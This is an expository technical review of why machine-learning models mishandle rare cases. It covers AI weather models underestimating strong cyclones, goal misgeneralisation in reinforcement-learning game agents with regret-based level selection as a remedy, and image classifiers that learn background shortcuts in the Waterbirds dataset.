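Models trained on strong storms can also underestimate them. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (October 2026) tested GenCast, FGN and FourCastNet 3 on a total of 178 cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* Among the 41 storms from 2025 with enough data to compare, FGN forecast the location better than the European physics-based ensemble for about 90%. But FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds, especially early in the forecast, and the physics-based ensemble was more accurate.

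The newer models had strong storms in their training data, so a complete lack of examples can't explain this as it explains the results of the removal experiment. One possible cause is that cyclones are rare. They cover only about 0.5% of the points in global climate simulations, so even a large error near a storm's centre has little effect on a loss averaged over the globe. Kieu, Luong and Nguyen (2025), in *NWP-Based Deep Learning for Tropical Cyclone Intensity Prediction*, argue that the rest of the atmosphere would dominate training even if developers added a term for storm intensity to the loss.

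Another cause is blurring, which can occur however many examples there are. Suppose a storm is equally likely to reach either of two places, with winds of 60 metres per second where it arrives and 10 at the other. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 35 at both. This average still depends on the input, unlike the optimal constant solution, but it removes the peak. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) attributes much of AI models' failure to predict extreme heat 10 to 15 days ahead to this kind of smoothing. Blurring is a less convincing explanation for FGN and GenCast, which produce separate scenarios instead of one average.

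The training data can also be too coarse. According to Kieu and colleagues, the eye of a very intense cyclone has a radius of about 30 to 50 kilometres, so ERA5 has only one or two grid points between the eye's centre and its edge. The highest wind on such a grid cannot exceed the true maximum and is usually lower. So even a network that reproduced ERA5 perfectly could make every strong storm too weak.

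The newer models provide some evidence for this last cause. Developers trained FGN and GenCast on ERA5 and then fine-tuned them on the European centre's operational data, which contain stronger storms. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the storms in the models' forecasts still had winds and pressures closer to those in ERA5. This suggests that the earlier training left a lasting effect, but the study didn't compare otherwise identical models with and without fine-tuning.

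Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes a study of Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora on roughly 200 storms. Both models predicted storm paths well. Aurora's storm strengths also matched ERA5 fairly closely, while Pangu-Weather was less accurate for the most intense storms. But ERA5 underestimates peak strength, so a forecast that matches it may still be too weak.

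The Rice researchers also found that winds near the storm centres often broke the balance between wind and pressure described earlier. Sun and colleagues found the same fault within about 200 kilometres of the centre whether or not FourCastNet had trained on strong storms. Because the networks that forecast strong storms well were no more physically consistent than those that failed, enforcing the balance might not fix the other networks' failure.

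The newer models make strong storms too weak, but in their forecasts wind still generally rises as pressure falls. Chalumeau and colleagues ranked the forecast storms by wind and by pressure and measured the correlation between the two rankings. It was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the operational data.

### Making storms to train on

Giving strong storms more weight in training can help if the data includes some. Otherwise, developers have to get examples elsewhere. Sun and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both suggest physics-based simulations, which can produce storms stronger than any on record.

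Kieu and colleagues dealt with coarse data by running ten simulations of an idealised cyclone, each covering ten days, on a grid as fine as 2 kilometres. Saving the results every ten minutes gave 14,400 snapshots. They varied how the simulator represented clouds and other small-scale processes, so that storms with the same peak wind could have different structures. Networks trained to read a storm's strength from these snapshots did better when the data properly represented small-scale processes. Reading a storm's strength from a snapshot is easier than forecasting how the storm will develop.

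Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, found a way to turn an ordinary hurricane into an extreme one. They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with learned corrections. Instead of adjusting the model's weights, gradient descent adjusted the starting weather to reduce

J = (Z − target)² + penalty for large changes + penalty for sudden jumps

where Z is the height of the 1,000 hPa pressure surface at a chosen place two days later. A low Z there means a strong storm. Starting from Hurricane Fiona of 2022, the method produced a storm that turned towards the east coast of the United States, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012. Its pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 976 hPa in the unaltered forecast and 940 hPa for the real Sandy.

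These storms would need careful checking before anyone trained on them. The grid was too coarse to represent the hurricane's core, and the method doesn't estimate how likely such a storm is. When the starting weather was instead changed at random 1,000 times, by similar amounts, none of the changes produced anything close to the hurricane. Hakim and Agrawal mention training data as one possible use for the storms, but their experiments only create them.

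*Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (2026) describes a neural network that can produce large collections of simulated cyclones. It imitates a detailed physics-based model using less than a three-hundredth of the computation. The developers improved its simulation of extremes partly by changing how they sampled and weighted the training data. But Sun and colleagues warn that such collections may be unreliable for storms stronger than those in the network's training data. If the network produces weaker storms instead, a forecasting model trained on its output would learn the same error.

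That doesn't always happen. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained a rainfall generator for southeast Texas without the 96 most extreme storm sequences, including Hurricane Harvey. They gave it the beginning of each missing storm and had it generate an extreme continuation. For a typical storm, about a third of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its true duration and peak intensity. This share did not fall systematically for more severe storms.

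The task may have been easier than FourCastNet's. The researchers removed extreme combinations of duration and intensity, so the remaining data could still include long storms and intense storms separately. They also requested an extreme storm, which gave the generator information that FourCastNet did not have. Finally, a storm generator is useful if some of the storms it produces are right, whereas a forecast has to give the real outcome a suitable probability.

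Corrections learned from familiar weather can sometimes carry over to unfamiliar conditions too. In *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections*, Bouabid, Hassanzadeh and Ferrari (2026) started with a network that had learned a climate model's errors in heavy rainfall. Brief retraining on historical data corrected these errors in both the current climate and a much warmer one absent from the training data. The researchers could check the results for the warmer climate because they used a more detailed climate model in place of real observations.

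## Game agents that rarely see the exception

The storm experiment did not show how few examples of strong storms would have been enough. Researchers can measure this kind of minimum in simple computer games, because a program generates as many levels as they need and they choose what share of the levels breaks the usual pattern.

The networks in these games learn by reinforcement learning. A program called an agent observes the state of the game, takes an action, receives a reward if the game gives one, and repeats. Its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, is a neural network. Nobody tells the network which action was correct. Training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected, and less likely if it led to less. The aim is a high average return, where the return from one attempt at a level is

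r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, so earlier rewards count more than later ones. Developers also use rewards to train language models, as a later case describes.

### Running past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game for testing how well agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. Touching an obstacle is fatal, and only the coin gives a reward.

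Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then placed the coin at random in new levels, the agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. In every training level, going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin.

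A second agent controlled a mouse in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner.

In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

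"Go to the wall" also fits the CoinRun levels, because the coin always lay next to a wall. To test whether the agent had learned this proxy or "go right", Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But the network had a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the policy. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to it. The critic had therefore learned to value the wall, while the policy, trained on the same levels as part of the same network, had learned to go right.

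### Goal or skill

Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. In new conditions, the agent still acts capably but earns little reward, because it behaves as if it were maximising a different reward. Getting stuck or running into an enemy is a different problem, a loss of skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the coin experiment to explain the term goal misgeneralisation.

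Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, observed both failures in one agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully and was penalised repeatedly. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its own penalties.

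Their definition also requires that the model could achieve the intended goal in the new setting with a little extra training. It does not require the network to represent a goal, so "go right" describes the CoinRun agent's behavior, whatever happens inside the network.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to distinguish the two failures using only behaviour. It estimates the probability that a path came from an agent heading for some location, rather than a device that reacts in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. In tests on artificial paths through a small grid, this probability was 99.99% for paths that led to the goal's old location and 7% for paths that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games.

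### Coins collected by accident

An agent that runs right will hit some coins on the way, so the share of coins it collects can be misleading. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected the coin in 59% of them. A program that chose at random between running right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.5%.

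The trained agent's small lead could come from avoiding monsters and pits. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

A better baseline is how the trained agent behaves when the coin is invisible to it. In Shah and colleagues' replication, making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's average reward. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than in a similar baseline, so the coin may have influenced those agents slightly.

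### How many exceptions are enough

A distinguishing example is a training example for which the proxy and the intended rule require different outputs. In these games, distinguishing examples are levels such as those with the coin in the middle. We call these levels exceptions.

Langosco and colleagues trained more CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing so in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. They did not test percentages between 0 and 2%.

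*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of exceptions in training from 0.001% to 10% in three maze games based on the earlier ones. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, which can be anywhere in the maze. The third has keys and chests, with few keys in ordinary levels and many in the exceptions. The researchers then tested the agents on exceptions.

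| Game | Proxy | Share of exceptions needed |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Go to the right-hand end | 2% or less |
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, the maze agents still did well on ordinary levels. On the exceptions, they kept their skills but followed the proxy, mostly reaching the corner or the dish, or carrying more keys than they could use.

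Even a small share of exceptions can be a large number. According to the published settings, a training run in the corner game used roughly 1.6 million levels. When 1% of these were exceptions, the agent trained on more than 15,000 of them and still failed.

### Why training can leave the failure in place

Let α be the share of exceptions in training, and suppose that every return lies between 0 and 1. The average return of a policy π is

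V(π) = (1 − α) V_ordinary(π) + α V_exception(π)

If a policy does as well as the best possible one on ordinary levels but earns nothing on exceptions, only the last term of its average return differs, by at most α. When exceptions make up 1% of levels, that difference is at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore leave an agent that still earns nothing on exceptions. The same arithmetic applies to cyclones in a weather model's training loss.

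The first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues extends this to what happens in use. Call a level C-distinguishing if some policy that is perfect by the proxy's standard falls more than C short of the best possible return. Suppose that such levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of the levels in use, and that the proxy causes no loss on the others. If training only guarantees an average return within ε of the best, and α ≤ ε, then there is a policy that

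- meets the training standard,
- pursues the proxy perfectly in use, and
- falls more than βC short of the best possible return in use.

With α = ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.9, a policy can be within 0.01 of the optimum in training and more than 0.9 below it in use.

The theorem proves only that such a policy exists. The intended policy meets the same training standard, and inductive bias determines which one training produces. The theorem also can't predict the thresholds in the table, because nobody knows in advance how close to the optimum a training run will get.

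The failure can also occur when the share of exceptions in training, α, is above ε. A policy that loses only a fraction c of the return on each exception reduces the average return by αc, so it can meet the training standard whenever αc ≤ ε. With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.1, exceptions could make up as much as 10% of training.

Rare cases are harder to learn from in reinforcement learning than in training on labelled examples, because the agent isn't shown the right answer. A classifier receives the correct label for every rare photograph, but a mouse that goes to the empty corner receives no reward and can learn where the cheese was only if it sometimes finds it by chance. The mouse also can't memorise the exceptions, as the image classifiers in the next case can, because the program keeps generating new levels.

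### Why the thresholds differ

One likely reason is how much reward the agent loses by following the proxy. In the dish game, collecting the dish ends the attempt, so a mouse that goes there first loses the whole reward. In the keys game, an agent that collects too many keys can still open the chests, only later. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, a delay of 50 steps reduces the reward by about 5%. If exceptions made up 10% of levels, that would lower the average return by only half a percent. The real loss can be larger, because the agent may not finish before the attempt ends at 128 steps.

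The corner game may need more exceptions than the dish game because of what the mouse learns from ordinary levels. In the dish game, the cheese and dish move from level to level, so the mouse has to learn to reach an object anywhere in the maze, and to handle the exceptions it only has to follow a different object. In the corner game, the mouse never has to go anywhere but the corner in ordinary levels. Lost reward doesn't explain the difference, since a mouse that stays in an empty corner earns nothing, just like one that goes to the wrong object in the dish game.

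The 1% threshold depends partly on how the input describes the game, a design choice unrelated to the levels. To make the dish easier to notice, the researchers included its position six times in the input and the cheese's position only once. When they included each position once, ordinary training worked fairly well even with very few exceptions. Extra copies of the dish's position made the failure much more likely.

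Longer training also helped when exceptions were not too rare. In the dish game with 0.1% exceptions, the agent gradually stopped following the proxy when training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, since longer training should bring the agent closer to the optimum. At lower shares of exceptions, longer training helped less, and even 1.5 billion steps were not enough to stop the agent from following the proxy. Training time can't explain the keys game's high threshold, because the agents in that game had already trained for twice as long as the others.

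### Which cue becomes the proxy

When two cues always appear together in training, the network's inductive bias influences which one it follows. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it followed colour rather than shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in a much larger set of experiments. They trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then tested them in mazes with two objects, often neither of which matched the training object exactly. Shape usually mattered more than colour, although the strength of the effect depended on the particular shape and colour. One maze experiment therefore cannot establish a general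 preference for either cue.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though nothing in training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score and used softmax to turn the scores of two objects into the probability of choosing each. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the more popular object in each remaining pair. About 90% of these predictions were right.

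Most of the agents had trained on one goal and then another, and they often remained attracted to features of the first goal after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agents learned to value the new shape much less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the goals could change an agent's final preferences considerably. This suggests that exceptions added late in training might have less effect than the same exceptions added at the start, although these experiments changed the goal instead of adding exceptions to an unchanged one.

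### Widening the range

Another way to add exceptions is to vary the coin's position slightly in every level. In their CoinRun replication, Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random in the last 20% of the level, and the resulting agents could collect coins anywhere, including near the start. The exceptions covered a small region but were very common. The coin's position varied in steps of 10%, so about two thirds of the levels had the coin before the end.

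Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random in a square region around the usual corner of the maze and increased the region's size. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese in other parts of the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. When the cheese is always near the corner, an agent loses little by going to the corner first, so even frequent exceptions give it only a weak reason to change.

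Abdel Sadek and colleagues combined the two restrictions by making exceptions rare and confining them to a region around the corner. Ordinary training did badly for every region size, including when the region covered the whole maze.

Training can also lack variety because the games end too early. In another game, Shah and colleagues rewarded agents for collecting apples and penalised them for being caught by monsters. Shields gave no reward, but each could destroy one monster. Agents trained on 25-step games almost always had monsters around them, so collecting shields was useful. In 200-step games, they kept collecting too many shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step games had experienced the later stage without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step games.

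### Choosing levels by regret

If ordinary training gives rare exceptions too little weight, a program can look for them and use them more often. It doesn't need to know which levels are exceptions, because it can look for levels where the agent does much worse than it could. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is

G(π, θ) = best possible return on θ − return of π on θ

Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mixture of levels. Minimax expected regret instead chooses the policy whose regret is smallest on the worst mixture an adversary could choose:

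minimise over π [ maximise over mixtures Λ of the average of G(π, θ) ]

Suppose a mouse always goes to the corner and the best possible return on every level is 1. If 1% of levels are exceptions, its average regret is 0.01. If an adversary selects only exceptions, the average regret rises to 1 and the policy is far from optimal.

The second theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues states that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible return on every mixture of levels. A policy that observes the whole level can in principle play each one perfectly, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on every mixture. The guarantee is weaker if part of the level is hidden, because there may then be no single policy that is best on every level.

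The theorem assumes an adversary that can find the worst levels, including ones that ordinary training would never produce. It also assumes that the reward is correct on the exceptions, but in practice it is not always correct, because designers may not have considered them.

Choosing the levels with the lowest return doesn't work, because in some mazes walls block the way to the cheese and every policy earns zero. When the researchers tried this in the corner game, impossible mazes made up about 80% of the adversary's collection in most runs, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary task. Impossible mazes have zero regret, so maximising regret does not favour them.

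In practice, programs approximate the adversary, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods for doing so. The first, prioritised level replay, keeps a collection of 4,096 levels. In some rounds, it generates new levels from the usual mixture, lets the agent play them without learning, and keeps those with the highest estimated regret. In other rounds, it trains the agent on levels from the collection and updates their regret estimates.

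The other method, ACCEL, adds a step after each round of training. It makes altered copies of the levels it has just used, estimates the agent's regret on the copies and keeps those with the highest estimates. In the main experiments, the alterations could add or remove walls or move the mouse's starting point, but they could not turn an ordinary level into an exception. Once ACCEL had found an exception, though, it could fill its collection with variations of it.

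Both methods usually raised the share of exceptions well above that in the original mixture. In the corner game with 1% exceptions, where ordinary training failed, every regret-based version succeeded. ACCEL did best when it received the exact best possible return for each level, calculated with a shortest-path algorithm. With that information, it performed well in all three games at every share of exceptions above zero, down to 0.001%. Because of the extra play, a run in the two cheese games took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for ordinary training.

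### When the search fails

A program can't replay an exception that it has never found. When exceptions made up 0.001% of the original mixture, a run would come across a few dozen at most, and the weaker versions of the search failed. At a share of zero, the standard versions had none to find. When the researchers let ACCEL move the cheese or change the number of keys and chests, it created its own exceptions and succeeded even from a share of zero, but someone first had to include those features among its possible changes. Even some of the more successful mice did badly at particular cheese positions.

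Poor estimates of regret are the other problem. Outside simple games, nobody can calculate the best possible return, so the usual estimate is

highest return the agent has ever had on the level − its current average return

If a mouse has never reached the cheese on a level, both numbers are zero, and the level appears to have no regret. The method therefore depends on occasional lucky successes, which are less likely in the keys game, where an exception has only three chests. In that game, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's greater flexibility hurt it by letting it follow the misleading estimates further.

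*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls such errors a fundamental challenge for this approach. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found related problems in mazes where a small share of random levels require the agent to use a key to get through a locked door. The standard regret estimates favour levels the agent already solves often. Methods that wait for random generation to produce the difficult levels also fail as the mazes get larger.

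They propose an estimate that scores a level highly if, during an attempt, the agent's predicted return was much higher than the return that followed. They also build each maze while the agent explores it, which makes it easier to tell which parts caused the difficulty. Together these changes beat the earlier methods, especially in large mazes. However, to exclude impossible levels, their estimate gives a score of zero to any level that the agent has never solved. The same rule would exclude an exception that the agent always fails because it follows a proxy.

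Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the CoinRun agent without rewarding it on any exceptions. Their program compared the training levels with unrewarded images from 50 levels where the coin's position was random. It produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After more training with the chosen reward, the agent collected 72% of the coins, compared with 59% before. An agent that maximised the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, collected 65%. The algorithm is proprietary, and they tested it only on CoinRun.

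## Bird photographs with unusual backgrounds

An image classifier trains on the same examples many times, unlike the agents in the maze games. It can learn the right label for every rare photograph in its training set and still mislabel new ones of the same kind. Researchers often study this with Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

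### Birds on the wrong background

The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of each type of bird appear on the matching background:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
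| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The 240 mismatched images (out of 4,795) are distinguishing examples because the background and the bird point to different labels. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

The background is an easy proxy for the bird's label because it alone predicts the label correctly for 95% of the training images. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) point out in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* that backgrounds also tend to have simple features and often fill most of the image.

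*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls reliance on such a proxy "shortcut learning". It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on new data from the same distribution, but fails under other conditions. For example, a network may fail to recognise a cow on a beach, or may report grazing sheep on an empty green hillside. An overfitted rule, by contrast, fails even on new data from the same distribution.

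In the simplest example, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the image and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched shape. Those training images contained no evidence that shape mattered rather than location. Waterbirds has 240 images that show the bird matters rather than the background, but ordinary training makes poor use of them.

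### Right on every training image

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever of the four groups the model does worst on. Sagawa and colleagues further trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on ImageNet, on Waterbirds until it labelled every training image correctly. On new images its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average weights each group by its share of the training set, so the smallest group makes up just over 1% of the average.

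One remedy is reweighting, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training set. A photograph of a waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as one of a landbird on land.

Another is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which minimises the average loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ [ max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, n_g is the number of training images in group g, and the sum is over those images. In practice, the method gives each group a weight and raises it when the group's loss is high, whereas reweighting fixes the weights in advance. Both methods require a group label for each training image.

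Group DRO helps little if the network can fit every training image. Once the loss is almost zero on every image, it is almost zero for the worst group too, so further training barely changes the network. When the task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces where blond men are rare, ordinary training and group DRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. On Waterbirds, group DRO did somewhat better than ordinary training even without extra regularisation.

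Sagawa and colleagues then made the penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger, which stopped the network from fitting every image:

| Training on Waterbirds | Worst group, training images | Worst group, new images | Average, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, usual penalty | 100.0% | 60.0% | 97.3% |
| Group DRO, usual penalty | 100.0% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 95.7% |
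| Group DRO, strong penalty | 97.5% | 84.6% | 96.6% |

When the network can't fit every training image, the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. Under ordinary training, the errors fall mostly on the rare groups because they contribute little to the average loss, while group DRO requires the network to stay accurate on them. Stopping after a single pass through the data had a similar effect, with worst-group accuracies of 6.7% for ordinary training and 86.0% for group DRO.

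Small groups still lose more accuracy between training and testing than large ones. To allow for this, the researchers added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant they tuned. The addition is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. In a final comparison, they tuned the settings of all three methods on a separate set of images with balanced backgrounds:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
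|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Reweighting | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Reweighting is less dependable than this table suggests. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where words such as "never" are correlated with contradiction, reweighting had a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

### The price of memorising

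In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) propose that a large network memorises the rare images, instead of learning to recognise the birds, because training favours whichever solution requires the least memorising.

Suppose that a training set has 95 typical images and 5 atypical ones, and that the network is large enough to memorise any of them. It can reach zero training error in two ways:

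- Use the background, which is right for the 95 typical images, and memorise the other 5.
- Use the bird. This works on either background, but birds are small and varied. If the network misreads the bird in 10% of the images, it has to memorise about 10.

A network that classifies by background has to memorise 5 images, compared with 10 if it classifies by the bird. But on new atypical images, the background rule is always wrong, while the bird rule is right 90% of the time. If the network misidentified only 2% of the birds, the bird rule would require less memorisation than the background rule.

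To make this precise, the researchers analysed a linear classifier that receives a bird feature, a background feature and a large number of random noise features. The noise is different in every image, so the classifier can memorise an image by giving weight to its particular noise without affecting its other answers. If the bird feature is much noisier than the background feature, the smallest sums of squared weights that fit all the data satisfy

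background rule: cost ≤ a + b × (number of rare examples)

bird rule: cost ≥ c × (number of all examples)

where a, b and c are constants. When rare examples are few enough, the background rule costs less. The accompanying theorem says that the worst-group error is then at least two thirds, but it requires that no more than about one example in 2,000 be rare. It therefore supports the mechanism without predicting the numbers for Waterbirds.

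Reweighting would multiply the loss on each of the 5 atypical images by 19, so that together they count as much as the 95 typical ones. For a small network that can't memorise, this makes the bird rule better, because the background rule now gets half of the weighted total wrong while the bird rule still gets 10% wrong. A large network can memorise the 5 images and bring their loss almost to zero, so multiplying that loss by 19 makes little difference. The weights also don't change how many images each rule leaves to memorise. For linear classifiers that can fit all the data, long training leads to the same solution with or without the weights. In experiments with deep networks, *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found that weighting had a clear effect early in training, which then mostly faded.

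Removing typical images does change how many images the network has to memorise. With 5 of each kind left, a network that relies on the background still has to memorise 5 images, but one that relies on the bird has to memorise only about 1. Sagawa and colleagues tried this on CelebA, keeping 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this balanced subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%. With reweighting on all the data, the worst-group error was 25.6% for the smallest network and above 60% for the largest ones.

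In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for where a network stores memorised images. Switching off up to three of a ResNet-50's channels (groups of units that apply the same weights across an image) changed accuracy on rare training images by up to 12 percentage points, compared with about 2 for common ones. Accuracy on new rare images changed much less, which is consistent with those channels storing particular training images. However, even with all its channels on, the network correctly labelled only 48% of the training images in one rare group and 70% in the other, so it had not memorised them all.

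### The bird was there all along

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested whether networks that rely on the background learn anything about birds. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, they trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of mismatched images, then tested them on the usual images and on birds against plain grey:

| Mismatched training images | Worst-group accuracy, usual backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
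|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 5% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| None | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Without a misleading background, all three networks recognised the birds about equally well. They had useful bird features even when every training image could be classified without them, but their last layer gave the background too much weight.

The researchers therefore kept the rest of the network unchanged and trained a new last layer on held-out images, with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Retraining the last layer had also partly corrected Santurkar and colleagues' networks on unseen kinds of animals and objects.

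The Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet and could have learned the bird features there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half. In training, each digit always appeared with the same class of image below it, and the networks scored 0% on images that broke this pairing. A new last layer could still identify the bottom half when it was another digit or a piece of clothing. It was much less reliable when the bottom half was a photograph of a car or truck, so a simple enough proxy can keep a network from learning the intended feature well.

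In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the share of rare examples in both stages of training while keeping the total amount of data the same. Retraining the last layer helped substantially only when the second stage was better balanced than the first. When Roder and Schweighofer removed all the mismatched images, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.7% to 15.1% for the method and from 74.9% to 33.4% for ordinary training. The second drop shows that the 240 mismatched images had helped ordinary training considerably, even though they didn't fully correct the background rule.

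### When memorising is necessary

Memorising rare examples is not always a fault. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that it can be necessary for high accuracy. He measures how far a network memorises training example i by

mem(i) = P(correct on example i after training with it) − P(correct on example i after training without it)

where the probabilities cover the randomness of training. A score near 1 means that the network gets the example right only because it trained on it.

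If a collection of dog and cat photographs contains only one Dalmatian, and the other photographs don't reveal its label, the network can fit that photograph only by memorising it. Memorising it may help the network label other Dalmatians correctly. Another photograph might be a freak case that never recurs. A learning method can't tell from one example of each which kind will come up again, so the safest policy is to memorise both.

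This matters when rare kinds together make up much of the data, a pattern known as a long tail. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds of input, whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. With ten classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and a method that doesn't fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

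Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the argument on real images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet and compared networks trained on a given image with those that weren't. About 32% of the images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing these images reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. They found 1,298 test images, about 2.6% of the total, that each depended strongly on one memorised training image, usually a visibly similar one.

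Feldman's argument and the Waterbirds results are compatible. A network cannot work out the Dalmatian's label from the other photographs, but it can learn what a gull looks like from gulls at sea and use that to recognise one in a forest. Memorising the forest gull is therefore unnecessary, and it removes the error that would have pushed the network away from the background rule. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) gives a similar account of the harm, in which a proxy such as the background and the memorised examples together bring the training loss to zero before the network has learned the more useful pattern. The paper also accepts that memorising is sometimes essential.

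Feldman and Zhang's work may also help explain why last-layer retraining works better on held-out images than on the original training images. In their tests on CIFAR-100, a faster method that retrained only the last layer completely failed to detect memorised examples, which suggests that most memorising happens in earlier layers. If so, a new last layer trained on the original images would receive features that already reflect the memorised labels.

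### Large pretrained models

Training on far more images has not removed the problem. Roder and Schweighofer tested three large models on Waterbirds without training them on it. Worst-group accuracy was 31.5% for CLIP (which matches images with text), 38.0% for SAM 3 (which finds objects in images), and 70.6% for Qwen3-VL (a vision-language model, here prompted to ignore the background). The background may not explain every error, because some Waterbirds labels are wrong and the models had no examples of how the researchers separated the two types of bird. But *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that CLIP's accuracy depended on how often the concepts in an image had appeared together in CLIP's training data.

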